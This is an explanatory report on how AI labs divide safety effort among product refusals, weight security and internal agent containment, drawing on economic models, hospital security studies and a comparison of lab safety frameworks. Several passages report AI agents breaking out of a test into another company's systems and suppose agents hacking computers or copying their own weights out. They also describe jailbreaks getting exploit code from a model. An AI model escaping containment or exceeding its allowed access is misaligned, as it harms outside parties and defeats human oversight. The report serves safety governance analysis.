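# How AI labs divide safety effort between product refusals and internal security

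## Three kinds of safeguard and what crowding out would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, try to keep those models from causing serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They divide this effort among three kinds of safeguard. Product safeguards limit what customers can get out of a released model. Weight security keeps outsiders and employees from stealing the files that make up the model. Internal agent containment limits what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) can do on the company's systems.

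Anyone with an account can test the product safeguards, but almost nobody outside the company can test the other two. This raises the question of whether labs favour the safeguards that customers, journalists and governments can see, and neglect the others as a result. Crowding out means that effort on one safeguard causes less effort on another than there would otherwise have been.

### One capability, three routes to harm

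Help with cyberattacks is a convenient example because in June 2026 Anthropic released one model with that ability in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stronger safeguards, for general use.

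Anthropic has trained Fable 5 to decline requests such as writing an attack on a hospital's network. It also runs classifiers, smaller models that read prompts and outputs during the conversation and block those in a forbidden category. The request then goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both count as refusals, since the customer doesn't get the attack code either way. Anthropic also analyses past use for signs of misuse, and a developer can check or ban accounts. Classifiers miss some harmful content, and users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide range of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still yields nothing dangerous. This interrupts some customers' debugging sessions.

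A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model elsewhere. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why weights are a good target. Training a frontier model takes data, expertise and enormous computing power; the reported cost for GPT-4 was $78 million. Running a stolen copy takes hardware, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights.

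A thief who has the weights can get around all the product safeguards. The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers, so the thief doesn't have to run them, and the developer has no account to ban. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief can remove them with further training. Only weight security protects against theft: encryption, guarded data centres, short lists of people with access, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them.

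RAND ranks the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop: amateurs at SL1, professional hackers making opportunistic attempts at SL2, crime syndicates and disloyal insiders at SL3, most standard operations of leading state hacking groups at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on lab security, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) has a parallel scale for research know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation.

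An agent can cause harm through internal deployment, without a hostile customer or a thief. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that develops it. An agent deployed this way may be able to read private code, run programs on company servers and launch training runs. If its task is hard enough, it may break into another computer because that looks like the quickest way to finish. There is no harmful request to refuse in this case, because nobody asked for an attack.

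The refusals are often missing anyway. Labs keep reduced-safeguard models, which are internal versions with refusals or classifiers removed, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do in a test. Researchers call versions that comply with any request "helpful-only". OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that models with reduced cyber refusals and no production classifiers had broken out of a test at OpenAI that month and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The safeguard against this is containment, which means isolating the agents, limiting their access, monitoring them and having a way to shut them down.

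In practice the routes overlap. An agent could copy its own weights to an outside server, so containing agents is also part of weight security. An employee could use a helpful-only model for private ends without stealing anything. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving AI and malicious insiders as the two main threats from internal models. Many of the same measures, such as access limits, logs and monitoring, help against both, so safeguards against staff misuse belong with the internal controls.

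Theft and internal misuse can also happen before there is any product to safeguard. This is the main argument of *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections, already called for weight security as well as product safeguards, as METR recorded in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But many of them centred on checks before public release. METR objected that this approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. A powerful model endangers people who never bought it as soon as the company has it, because someone can steal it, staff can misuse it, or it can pursue goals nobody intended. A test just before launch does little or nothing about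 these risks.

METR added that a company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the product and the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company holds the weights. The period before release can also last weeks or months. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and that GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI.

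### Who can check

Anyone with an account and some patience can test a refusal, and the result can have consequences quickly. An outside finding about Anthropic's Fable 5 changed a product safeguard in under three weeks. Three days after the model's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Although its own tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

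The internal side has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper note that regulators get signals about a released product from user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, whether or not the company cooperates. Internal deployment generates none of these signals. Apart from what the law requires it to report, the company decides what information to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as the ones AI researchers understand least. Public information about the security of model weights is also limited. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker goes through the RAND levels and then gives a personal estimate, warning first that this is "not publicly stated anywhere".

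Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a published account of how a lab vets its staff and watches for intruders would help intruders. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report much more than they do now, but even they would send the details on insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex.

Even product safeguards are only partly visible from outside. A tester can learn whether a refusal holds, but not how many people built it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices, complained in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) that Google DeepMind had published almost no information about its product safeguards, and that at some companies it was unclear whether the safeguards were on all the time. Still, the difference in visibility is large enough that someone who counts published work and public tests will probably find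 product safeguards ahead even at a lab that divides its effort evenly.

### What there is to divide

The resources are staff, money, computing power and management attention, and some are much easier for a lab to shift than others.

Staff can be reassigned quickly. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring people from various teams. But someone who trains classifiers won't necessarily know how to secure a data centre. Money pays for guards, hardware and outside testers. It may well be the least scarce of the four for companies valued at hundreds of billions of dollars, but that is a guess without access to their budgets.

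The trade-off is more direct for computing power. Classifiers run alongside customers' conversations and monitors alongside internal agents' work, and both use capacity that the company could use to train or serve models. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, after the July incident, it was investing significantly more compute in monitoring its models' reasoning, redirecting staff to security, safety and alignment, and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

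Management attention is the hardest to count. It includes the hours executives spend on a launch, a regulator or a breach, and also who can stop a project by objecting. RAND's list for SL4 includes a security team with the power to refuse to compromise security for other stakeholders, which takes very little money but requires management to give up a great deal of authority.

Internal security slows research, for example when a researcher has to wait two days for access to a model, and these delays don't appear in a safety budget. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Internal security may therefore compete mainly with the speed of research, and hardly at all with refusals.

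### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that labs neglect their internal controls could mean that those controls get a small share of the effort. Checking this requires figures for people, dollars or chips by purpose, a total to divide them by, and a rule for counting work that serves two purposes, such as a monitoring system that covers both customers and internal agents. Published figures are rarely that detailed. For example, when Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff, it didn't say how many people it started with or which teams the added staff left. The starting number matters because going from 10 to 20 people would affect the rest of the company much less than going from 200 to 400.

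Or the person could mean that internal controls get less than the risk warrants. Even a very small share of effort can't establish this, because some protections are cheap. An even split would also be an arbitrary target, since RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. The evidence has to cover how strong the protection is, how much harm could come by each route and, ideally, how much safety a bit more effort would add. Stein-Perlman makes this kind of argument. In August 2025 he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had decent evidence for the robustness of their product safeguards against biological misuse, but that plans against weight theft and misaligned models were much less on track. He also thought theft and misalignment were the larger dangers, partly because a company can stop offering a model widely if misuse by customers gets bad enough.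 *Closing the AI Security Gap* reaches a similar conclusion based on the capabilities of the models that labs use internally. A reader who worries more about misuse by customers than about theft could accept most of the facts in both and still reject the conclusion.

These two claims are easy to confuse. METR wrote in 2025 that measures such as internal monitoring and earlier testing were "much more neglected" than tests before release. That sounds like a claim about both shares and need, and METR gave no figures for either.

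Crowding out is the further claim that internal controls get less effort *because* product safeguards get more. Testing it requires knowing what the same lab would have done in the same year with less pressure on its products, which nobody can observe. Weak internal controls are not enough to show crowding out. A lab might neglect containment because it slows research, because managers did not expect agents to break out, or because nobody has yet solved the engineering. In any of those cases, a lab that cut its spending on refusals would have no particular reason to spend the savings on security.

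More persuasive evidence would be staff or chips moving from internal security to product safeguards, with internal deadlines slipping when they moved, or documents in which managers weighed one against the other. Sudden outside demands can also help test for crowding out. The export controls of June 2026 increased the pressure on Anthropic's product safeguards for reasons unrelated to its internal security. If containment work slowed there in those weeks but not at labs the order didn't cover, crowding out would be a likely explanation.

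Work on product safeguards could also strengthen internal security. A lab can run the classifiers and monitors it built for customers on its internal agents with little extra effort. But it has to choose to do so, and OpenAI acknowledged after the July incident that it had not extended its product safeguards to all of its internal evaluations.

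## What economic theory and security budgets in other fields predict

A school that pays its teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably get better scores. It may also get less curiosity and creative thinking, since tests don't measure those and teachers have limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) generalizes this problem in a model where an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others. The worker weighs what each task pays against the effort it takes. Paying her for the measured task makes her work harder at it and give less attention to the rest.

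If we apply this to an AI lab, the lab is the worker, and the employer is a loose group of customers, journalists and officials who reward it with sales, good press and permission to operate. They can measure the lab's product safeguards, but mostly can't measure how well it secures model weights or contains its internal agents.

### A lab that works for credit

Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff. It assigns x of them to product safeguards and y to internal security, and the true benefit to the world is 10√x + 10√y. The square roots represent diminishing returns. Going from one person to four doubles the benefit, but adding a fifth raises it by only about 12%. For simplicity, the example assumes that both kinds of work are equally valuable, so the best split is 50/50, with a benefit of about 141.

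The lab's managers, however, care about outside credit, which is √x + 0.25√y for x people on product safeguards and y on internal controls, because outsiders notice internal work a quarter as much. The managers will move people between the two until one more person would earn the same credit on either. An extra person earns about 1/(2√x) on product safeguards and 0.25/(2√y) on internal controls, and these are equal when y is one sixteenth of x. That puts about 94 people on product safeguards and 6 on internal controls, and the true benefit falls from 141 to 121.

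The lopsided split loses only 14% because, under the square-root assumption, the first few people on any task are very productive. That assumption may overstate what a small internal security team achieves, since a partial defence can be worth little against a capable thief. If internal controls achieved nothing until 20 people worked on them, the benefit of the same 94/6 split would be only 97.

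### Why crowding out needs a scarce resource

The internal side is about 44 people short of the best split, but nothing so far shows that the extra people on product safeguards caused the shortage. To test whether they did, suppose that outsiders at first cared little about either kind of work and gave each a weight of 0.25. A scandal over chatbots then makes refusals newsworthy, and the weight on product safeguards rises to 1. The effect on internal staffing depends on how the lab gets its people.

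| How the lab gets staff | Product and internal staff before | Product and internal staff after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed team of 100 | 50 and 50 | 94.1 and 5.9 |
| Each hire costs more than the last | 24.5 and 24.5 | 94.1 and 5.9 |
| Unlimited hiring at a constant price | 5.9 and 5.9 | 94.1 and 5.9 |

With unlimited hiring, the lab adds internal staff until the credit from one more person, 0.125/√y, no longer covers the cost of hiring them. That calculation doesn't include the number of product staff, x, so the number of internal staff, y, stays at 5.9 whatever happens to x. (The example sets the cost at 0.0515 units of credit per person, which makes all three cases end in the same place. In the middle row, the cost of a hire rises in proportion to total staff.) The internal side is still badly neglected, since it would also have 94 people if its work earned as much credit as product work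 does at the new level, but the shortfall doesn't come from taking staff away from it.

A headcount taken only after the change would show 94 people on product safeguards and 6 on internal security in all three labs. In the first lab, internal security lost one person for each person added to product safeguards. In the second it lost about one for every four added, and in the third it lost none. To distinguish the labs, an observer would need figures from before the change or some knowledge of what was scarce.

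In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when only one of two tasks can be measured, the best reward for it is proportional to B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the true values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task makes extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work lost for each unit of measured work gained. If it is zero, the two tasks don't compete, and the employer can reward one without harming the other. If it is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one. This is the case for a lab that builds a monitor for customers' conversations and reuses it on its own agents.

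For most of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker's cost of effort depends only on her total effort across tasks, so more pay for one task always pulls attention from the others. That is reasonable for one person's working day, but whether it holds for a company is an open question, and the answer probably differs by resource. A rich lab can buy more security equipment without spending less on classifiers, but it can't add hours to its chief executive's day. Experienced security engineers and advanced chips are somewhere in between.

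The model also implies that employers should weaken rewards for the measurable task in some cases. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to be careful and helpful, which is hard to check. If care matters enough, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. By the same logic, a government that presses a lab hard on refusals but can't inspect its security could make the lab less safe. But no single party controls all of a lab's incentives the way the homeowner controls the builder's. A newspaper that exposes a jailbreak, for example, has no say over what customers or regulators reward.

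Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two identical workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the tasks that are hardest to monitor. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without causing her to neglect hard-to-monitor tasks, because she has none. For a lab, this would mean giving security its own staff and budget, separate from the team that works on product refusals. The separation helps only until executives cut the security budget, which they could do the next year because they set both teams' budgets.

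Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for workers who enjoy part of their work and will do some of it for a flat wage. Many people at AI labs worry about stolen model weights and uncontrolled agents, and would work on these problems without outside credit. Lab leaders can also see much more of their own security than outsiders can. Both facts make a weight of 0.25 on internal work look low, though it is hard to say by how much.

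### Losses that fall on other people

Besides credit, the other reason to spend on security is the cost of a break-in. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) bases a widely used model on this cost. In the model, a firm holds valuable information, such as a strategic plan. Its expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds without further protection, times the damage in dollars. Spending on security lowers the second probability, but each additional dollar lowers it by less. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

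How soon that happens depends on the curve linking spending to the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves. In the first, an attack succeeds with probability v/(αz + 1)^β, where v is the starting vulnerability, z is the amount spent, and α and β (at least 1) measure how effective the spending is. In the second, the probability is v^(αz+1). They proved that for both families, the firm should spend less than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss, and often much less.

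In one of their examples, which uses the first family with α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the expected loss is $400,000 and the information is so exposed that any attack would succeed. The first dollar of spending prevents $4 of expected loss. Returns then shrink until, at $100,000 of spending, one more dollar prevents $1 of expected loss. At that point the firm has halved its chance of a breach by spending 25% of the original expected loss.

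If nine tenths of the damage would instead fall on other people, the firm counts only $40,000 of the expected loss as its own. Its first dollar of security would save it only 40 cents, so it spends nothing. The same is true whenever its share is a quarter or less. The total expected loss stays at $400,000, when $100,000 of security would have cut it to $200,000, so the firm and everyone else are together $100,000 worse off.

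Spending drops to zero in this case because the stakes are small. If the total expected loss were $40 million on the same curve, a firm that bore all of it would spend $1.9 million and leave a 5% chance of a successful attack. A firm that bore a tenth of it would spend about $530,000 and leave a 16% chance. The second firm seems closer to a big AI lab, which would have a real security programme but be about three times as likely to suffer a successful attack as it would be if it bore the whole loss.

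If someone used stolen weights or a paid account to help make a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people with no connection to the lab. Losses to outsiders would lead a lab to skimp on both refusals and security, so they can't by themselves explain why one would lag behind the other. Explaining that gap requires something that offsets this incentive on the product side, and credit from outsiders is the obvious candidate.

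Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, 37% of the expected loss, is unsuitable for setting a budget to protect frontier model weights. Other assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach can justify spending nearly the whole expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that new security has no fixed costs, which is wrong for a guarded data centre, and they explicitly excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. Their model still applies in one respect, which is that a firm weighs security spending against its own losses and so will spend too little when most of the losses fall on others.

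In their second family of curves, moderate spending barely helps when information is very vulnerable. In their example, where the expected loss is $400,000 times the vulnerability, spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. A lab that thought a top intelligence agency would get in whatever it did might therefore sensibly spend little on stopping one. RAND considered protection against such an agency not yet possible in 2024. The lab would look negligent from outside, but its low security spending would not be evidence that product refusals had crowded security out.

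### Why a lab might prefer locks to refusals

Gordon and Loeb count the leak of strategic information to competitors as a loss to the firm itself. A rival that obtained a copy of an AI lab's weights could sell a model that the lab had spent a fortune training. Refusals, meanwhile, annoy paying customers. Anthropic's broad cyber classifiers interrupt some customers' ordinary debugging, and customers who are interrupted often enough can switch to another company. On this view, the profit motive already favours internal security, but labs need outside pressure to invest in product safeguards.

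In the worked example, if lost sales cancel three quarters of the credit for product safeguards, their weight falls to 0.25 and the fixed team of 100 splits evenly again. If the fear of losing the model to a rival then doubles the weight on internal work to 0.5, the split becomes 20 for product safeguards and 80 for internal controls. So which kind of work is neglected depends on the size of these effects, which nobody outside the labs has measured.

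Some evidence from other industries suggests that firms pay for their own breaches. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* cites an estimate that the median breach at a US firm between 2005 and 2014 cost $200,000, including the investigation, legal costs and fines. It also cites a finding that hospitals lost outpatient visits and admissions in the long run after a breach. A $200,000 loss is minor for a large company, though the median doesn't show how much the rare, most damaging breaches cost.

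A lab's own interest gives it more reason to prevent commercial theft than espionage. A competitor that sells access to a stolen model takes the lab's customers, but a state agency that copies the weights and runs them secretly may cost the lab almost nothing, and the lab may never find out. Stolen weights also lose their commercial value when a better model comes out, while remaining just as useful for building a weapon.

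Labs have the weakest incentive to invest in agent containment. An agent that breaks out can damage another company first, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, while the lab mostly faces embarrassment and legal risk. Containment also slows down research, which is what the lab most wants to speed up. The example combined weight security and containment as y for convenience, but the incentives behind them are quite different.

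Some customers want product safeguards. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, wants one that won't embarrass it. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep officials happy with their refusals, since the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

### Airports and the attackers who went elsewhere

In a 1978 study, the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after US airports installed metal detectors in 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. The next question was whether the hijackers had given up or turned to something else.

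In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the pattern of attacks changed when governments introduced any of six policies. They modelled the types of attack together, so that the number of each type depended on the recent history of all of them. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama, where Enders later worked, describes the shift to other complicated operations, such as kidnapping, as one for one.

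Public Safety Canada, the Canadian government's security department, summarises the evidence more cautiously. It accepts that detectors reduce hijackings but says only that attackers may switch to other kinds of attack. It also reports that fortifying embassies doesn't appear to reduce attacks on them, so displacement isn't the only way a visible defence can fail.

Enders and Sandler found that attackers shifted to other kinds of attack after airports installed metal detectors. People often cite this case to show that visible security drains effort from other kinds, but the study had no data on whether governments took guards away from embassies to pay for the detectors. The finding does suggest that stronger refusals can increase an AI lab's need for internal security. If refusals become hard to get around, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, so a lab that keeps its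 security the same becomes less well protected relative to the threat.

Displacement from misuse to theft is plausible only for attackers who can do both, such as states. A group that can hijack a plane can probably also carry out a kidnapping, but someone with a $20 subscription who is blocked by a classifier usually can't break into a data centre, and will more likely try another company's model. The behaviour of an AI agent inside the lab doesn't depend on how well refusals work on customers.

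### Hospitals that bought security and hospitals that used it

Hospital data are more relevant to the question because they record what the defenders did. US hospitals must disclose breaches of patient data, and an industry database lists the hospitals' security tools.

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared tools that organisations bought before any breach with tools they bought in response to one. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes the sample as 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Kwon and Johnson used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of failures over time. When they measured the tools by monetary value, each unit of advance spending was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower. Spending after a breach made no detectable difference.

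They then compared organisations that were subject to a legal requirement with those that weren't. Each unit of advance spending brought a benefit of about 1% under the law, compared with about 4% without it. A plausible explanation is that organisations with a rule to satisfy buy what it requires and think less about their own weak points. This lower return seems to weaken the case for regulating the hidden side of AI safety, but the same table also shows a benefit from the law. For an organisation with no advance spending, the law was associated with a failure rate about a fifth as high.

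The laws were not randomly assigned to hospitals, and places that pass security laws may differ in other ways. The estimate of how much the law weakens spending is also imprecise, with a standard error about half the size of the effect. Kwon and Johnson found larger benefits from advance spending for whole states than for single organisations, which suggests that one hospital's security also protects its neighbours. In that case, Gordon and Loeb's model would predict too little spending.

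In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues studied whether owning security tools is enough. They followed over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013, and counted how many of up to ten technologies, from firewalls to iris scanners, each hospital had. They distinguished substantive adopters, which build a tool into daily work, from symbolic adopters, which acquire it mainly to look respectable. In an interview published by the University of Alberta (*Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well*, 2018), Block compared symbolic adopters to people who buy an alarm system "for the sticker" and never turn it on.

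Across all the hospitals, having more tools was associated with slightly more breaches, the opposite of what Angst and colleagues had expected. They found different patterns when they divided the hospitals into two groups. In the substantive group, breaches rose from 2005 to 2006 and then levelled off. In the symbolic group, breaches were no more common at first but rose every year. By 2013, the estimated yearly probability of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for a symbolic hospital than for a substantive one with the same number of tools. Only 121 hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group must have been small.

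The study's weakness is that nobody observed whether hospitals actually used the security technology they had adopted. Angst and colleagues used a statistical procedure to group hospitals by how their breaches changed over time, then labelled the group that got worse "symbolic". In support, they showed that hospitals in this group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit and less innovative with technology, much as their theory implied, although the result for teaching hospitals was the opposite of what they expected. How breaches were counted also matters. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in it, which gave 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases.

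Still, the distinction is useful for reading what AI labs publish. A list of internal controls can show that a lab has a monitoring system, but not whether anyone acts on the alerts. Angst and colleagues also argued that hospitals in large chains adopt security in earnest partly because regulators and the press watch them. If that's right, more scrutiny of labs' internal security would do more good than less scrutiny of their product refusals.

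The comparison breaks down because hospitals and AI labs face different disclosure rules. A hospital that loses patients' records has to report it, and these studies exist because of those reports. They also measure common breaches of patient data, including accidents by staff, so we can learn little from them about a state's best hackers or a misbehaving AI agent.

### Security theater

The alarm sticker is an example of what the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003), called "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He drew many of his examples from airport security after the attacks of September 2001. He objected partly because money spent on such measures is not available for investigation or emergency response. This crowding-out argument assumes a fixed budget.

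Schneier softened his view in a 2007 essay, *In Praise of Security Theater*. He had seen hospital bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of the ward. The bracelets can't prevent much, because strangers so rarely abduct babies from hospitals, but they calm parents, whose fear is larger than the danger. He made a similar case for the tamper-resistant packaging that followed the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, even though a poisoner with a syringe could defeat it. He concluded that a visible measure has value when people feel less safe than they are, but makes matters worse when they already feel safer than they are.

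Visible measures can also deter intruders. Angst and colleagues begin with interviews in which burglars said they avoided houses with alarm stickers. But the researchers also suggest that a hospital that advertises its advanced security may attract hackers who want to boast about beating it.

Refusals stop some misuse, so they aren't security theater in Schneier's sense. But they could also make people feel safe from risks they don't address. An official who spends a day failing to get a dangerous answer out of a chatbot may come away reassured about the whole company, although the test didn't cover who can copy the model's weights. By Schneier's standard, that reassurance would be harmful if officials already worry too little about theft and rogue agents, but harmless or even useful if they worry too much.

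### What ordinary companies spend

Corporate budgets offer a rough benchmark. An annual survey of chief information security officers by IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiters Artico Search found that security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025, according to the technology news site DIGIT (2025). *Security share of IT budget*, a guide to such benchmarks, gives the sample as 587 security chiefs. Retail and hospitality companies spend a much smaller share on security, at 5.8% of their IT budgets, or 0.75% of revenue, in an industry survey for 2026 cited in Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*.

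A falling share of IT spending does not necessarily mean a smaller security budget. Security's share fell by a percentage point in 2025, but security budgets still grew by 4% on average (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*). IT spending as a whole must therefore have grown by roughly 13 or 14%. Security's share could fall in the same way at an AI lab whose security team grows every year while its product business grows faster.

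Budgets were tighter in 2026. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reported IANS's finding that AI dominated new security spending while overall funding stayed flat. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) described overall growth as relatively modest. Security chiefs with flat budgets are close to the first row of the table above, where a new priority has to displace an old one. Frontier labs have been growing very fast, so they are closer to the third row, at least for resources they can buy.

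None of these percentages makes a sensible target for a lab. Most of a lab's computing bill goes to chips for training and running models, and a tenth of that bill would be a very large security budget. A lab could spend a far smaller share and be well protected, or match the benchmark and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

### Predictions to test

If the models and the evidence from other fields apply to AI labs, they should show up in four ways.

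1. When a government or a scandal forces sudden work on product safeguards, internal security should slow down at the affected lab and not at its competitors. The delay should appear first in executives' decisions, senior engineers' time and computing power. If internal work keeps its pace, the lab isn't short of anything the two sides share, and weak internal controls there have some other cause.

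2. Labs that give their security staff a separate budget, separate computing power and a direct line to the top should have smaller delays than labs where the same people cover both sides. A separate team on the organisation chart that lends its engineers to every product launch shouldn't count.

3. If labs mainly guard against their own losses, weight security should be ahead of agent containment, and protection against rivals and criminals should be ahead of protection against states. Companies that give their weights away should spend very little on guarding them after release. Containment as strong as weight security would be evidence against this account.

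4. When a law, an insurer or a large customer starts to inspect an internal control, work on that control should increase, and policies and purchases should appear before better results in tests. If the lab's resources are fixed, work on product safeguards should fall at the same time; if it can hire freely, they should hold steady.

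## What safety frameworks and laws require for each kind of safeguard

Safety frameworks and laws are public, so they are the easiest evidence to get. They show what a company has promised and what employees, regulators or journalists can hold it to, but not the resources it commits. The frameworks contain almost no figures for resources, apart from Anthropic's old expectation that 5–10% of its staff would work on security. A lab could promise strict containment but assign only two people to it, or have an excellent security team that no policy mentions.

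In December 2025, METR compared the written safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve included safeguards on deployed models, and all except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, included weight security. Eight set conditions for halting a model's development. Containing internal agents isn't one of the nine elements that METR compares, although Google DeepMind, xAI and a few others list misalignment or loss of control as a risk. The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. With weapons and cyberattacks, the danger comes from a person who wants to misuse the model, so guarding the product and the weights is the natural response.

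### Six frameworks compared

The table covers six of the frameworks. Anthropic's is the July 2026 version, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026. The other four are the versions METR compared in December 2025. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

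| Company | Trigger | Product safeguards | Weight security | Internal use | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Classifiers at least as robust as its first generation | At least its current controls; SL4 only as advice to the industry | Public reports on the riskiest internal models | Outsiders can test classifiers but not security |
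| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Robust safeguards before it deploys a High model | Security controls during development from High upwards | Further safeguards during development at Critical | OpenAI rates its own models and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Safety case before wide release | Roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Safety case for large-scale internal use at the AI research levels | Specific security levels, which the company applies to itself |
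| Meta | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | No release at high risk | Restricted access and protection against hacking | Stops development at critical risk if it can't reduce the risk | Qualitative |
| xAI | Test results for malicious use and loss of control | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Protection against motivated thieves not backed by a state | No condition for halting development | Numerical, but on tests xAI chooses |
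| Microsoft | Ability in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy, from low to critical | Stronger at higher risk levels | Stronger at higher risk levels | Can halt development if safeguards fall short | Qualitative |

Very little of this is precise enough for outsiders to test, and they can catch a broken promise only on the product side. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained using written rules about what to block. A tester could show that Anthropic had broken this commitment by finding that newer classifiers were easier to get past. For security, the same passage commits it to "a number of noteworthy security controls", and outsiders couldn't tell if one of them were removed.

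Google DeepMind is more specific about security, recommending roughly security level 2 (SL2) for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that would greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker that a security team could imitate in a test. However, the recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google DeepMind itself decides whether it has met them.

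On Microsoft's scale, a model can count as low-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by not responding to questions about such attacks. Refusals can therefore lower a model's rating, and with it the protection the model gets, even though someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing. Microsoft also promises to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which should fix the problem if the testers use a version without refusals.

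### Anthropic's paired standards

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with a Deployment Standard for the product and a Security Standard for the weights. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background build a biological weapon needed both standards at level 3. This made it harder for work on refusals to crowd out security, because Anthropic couldn't satisfy the policy with better refusals alone.

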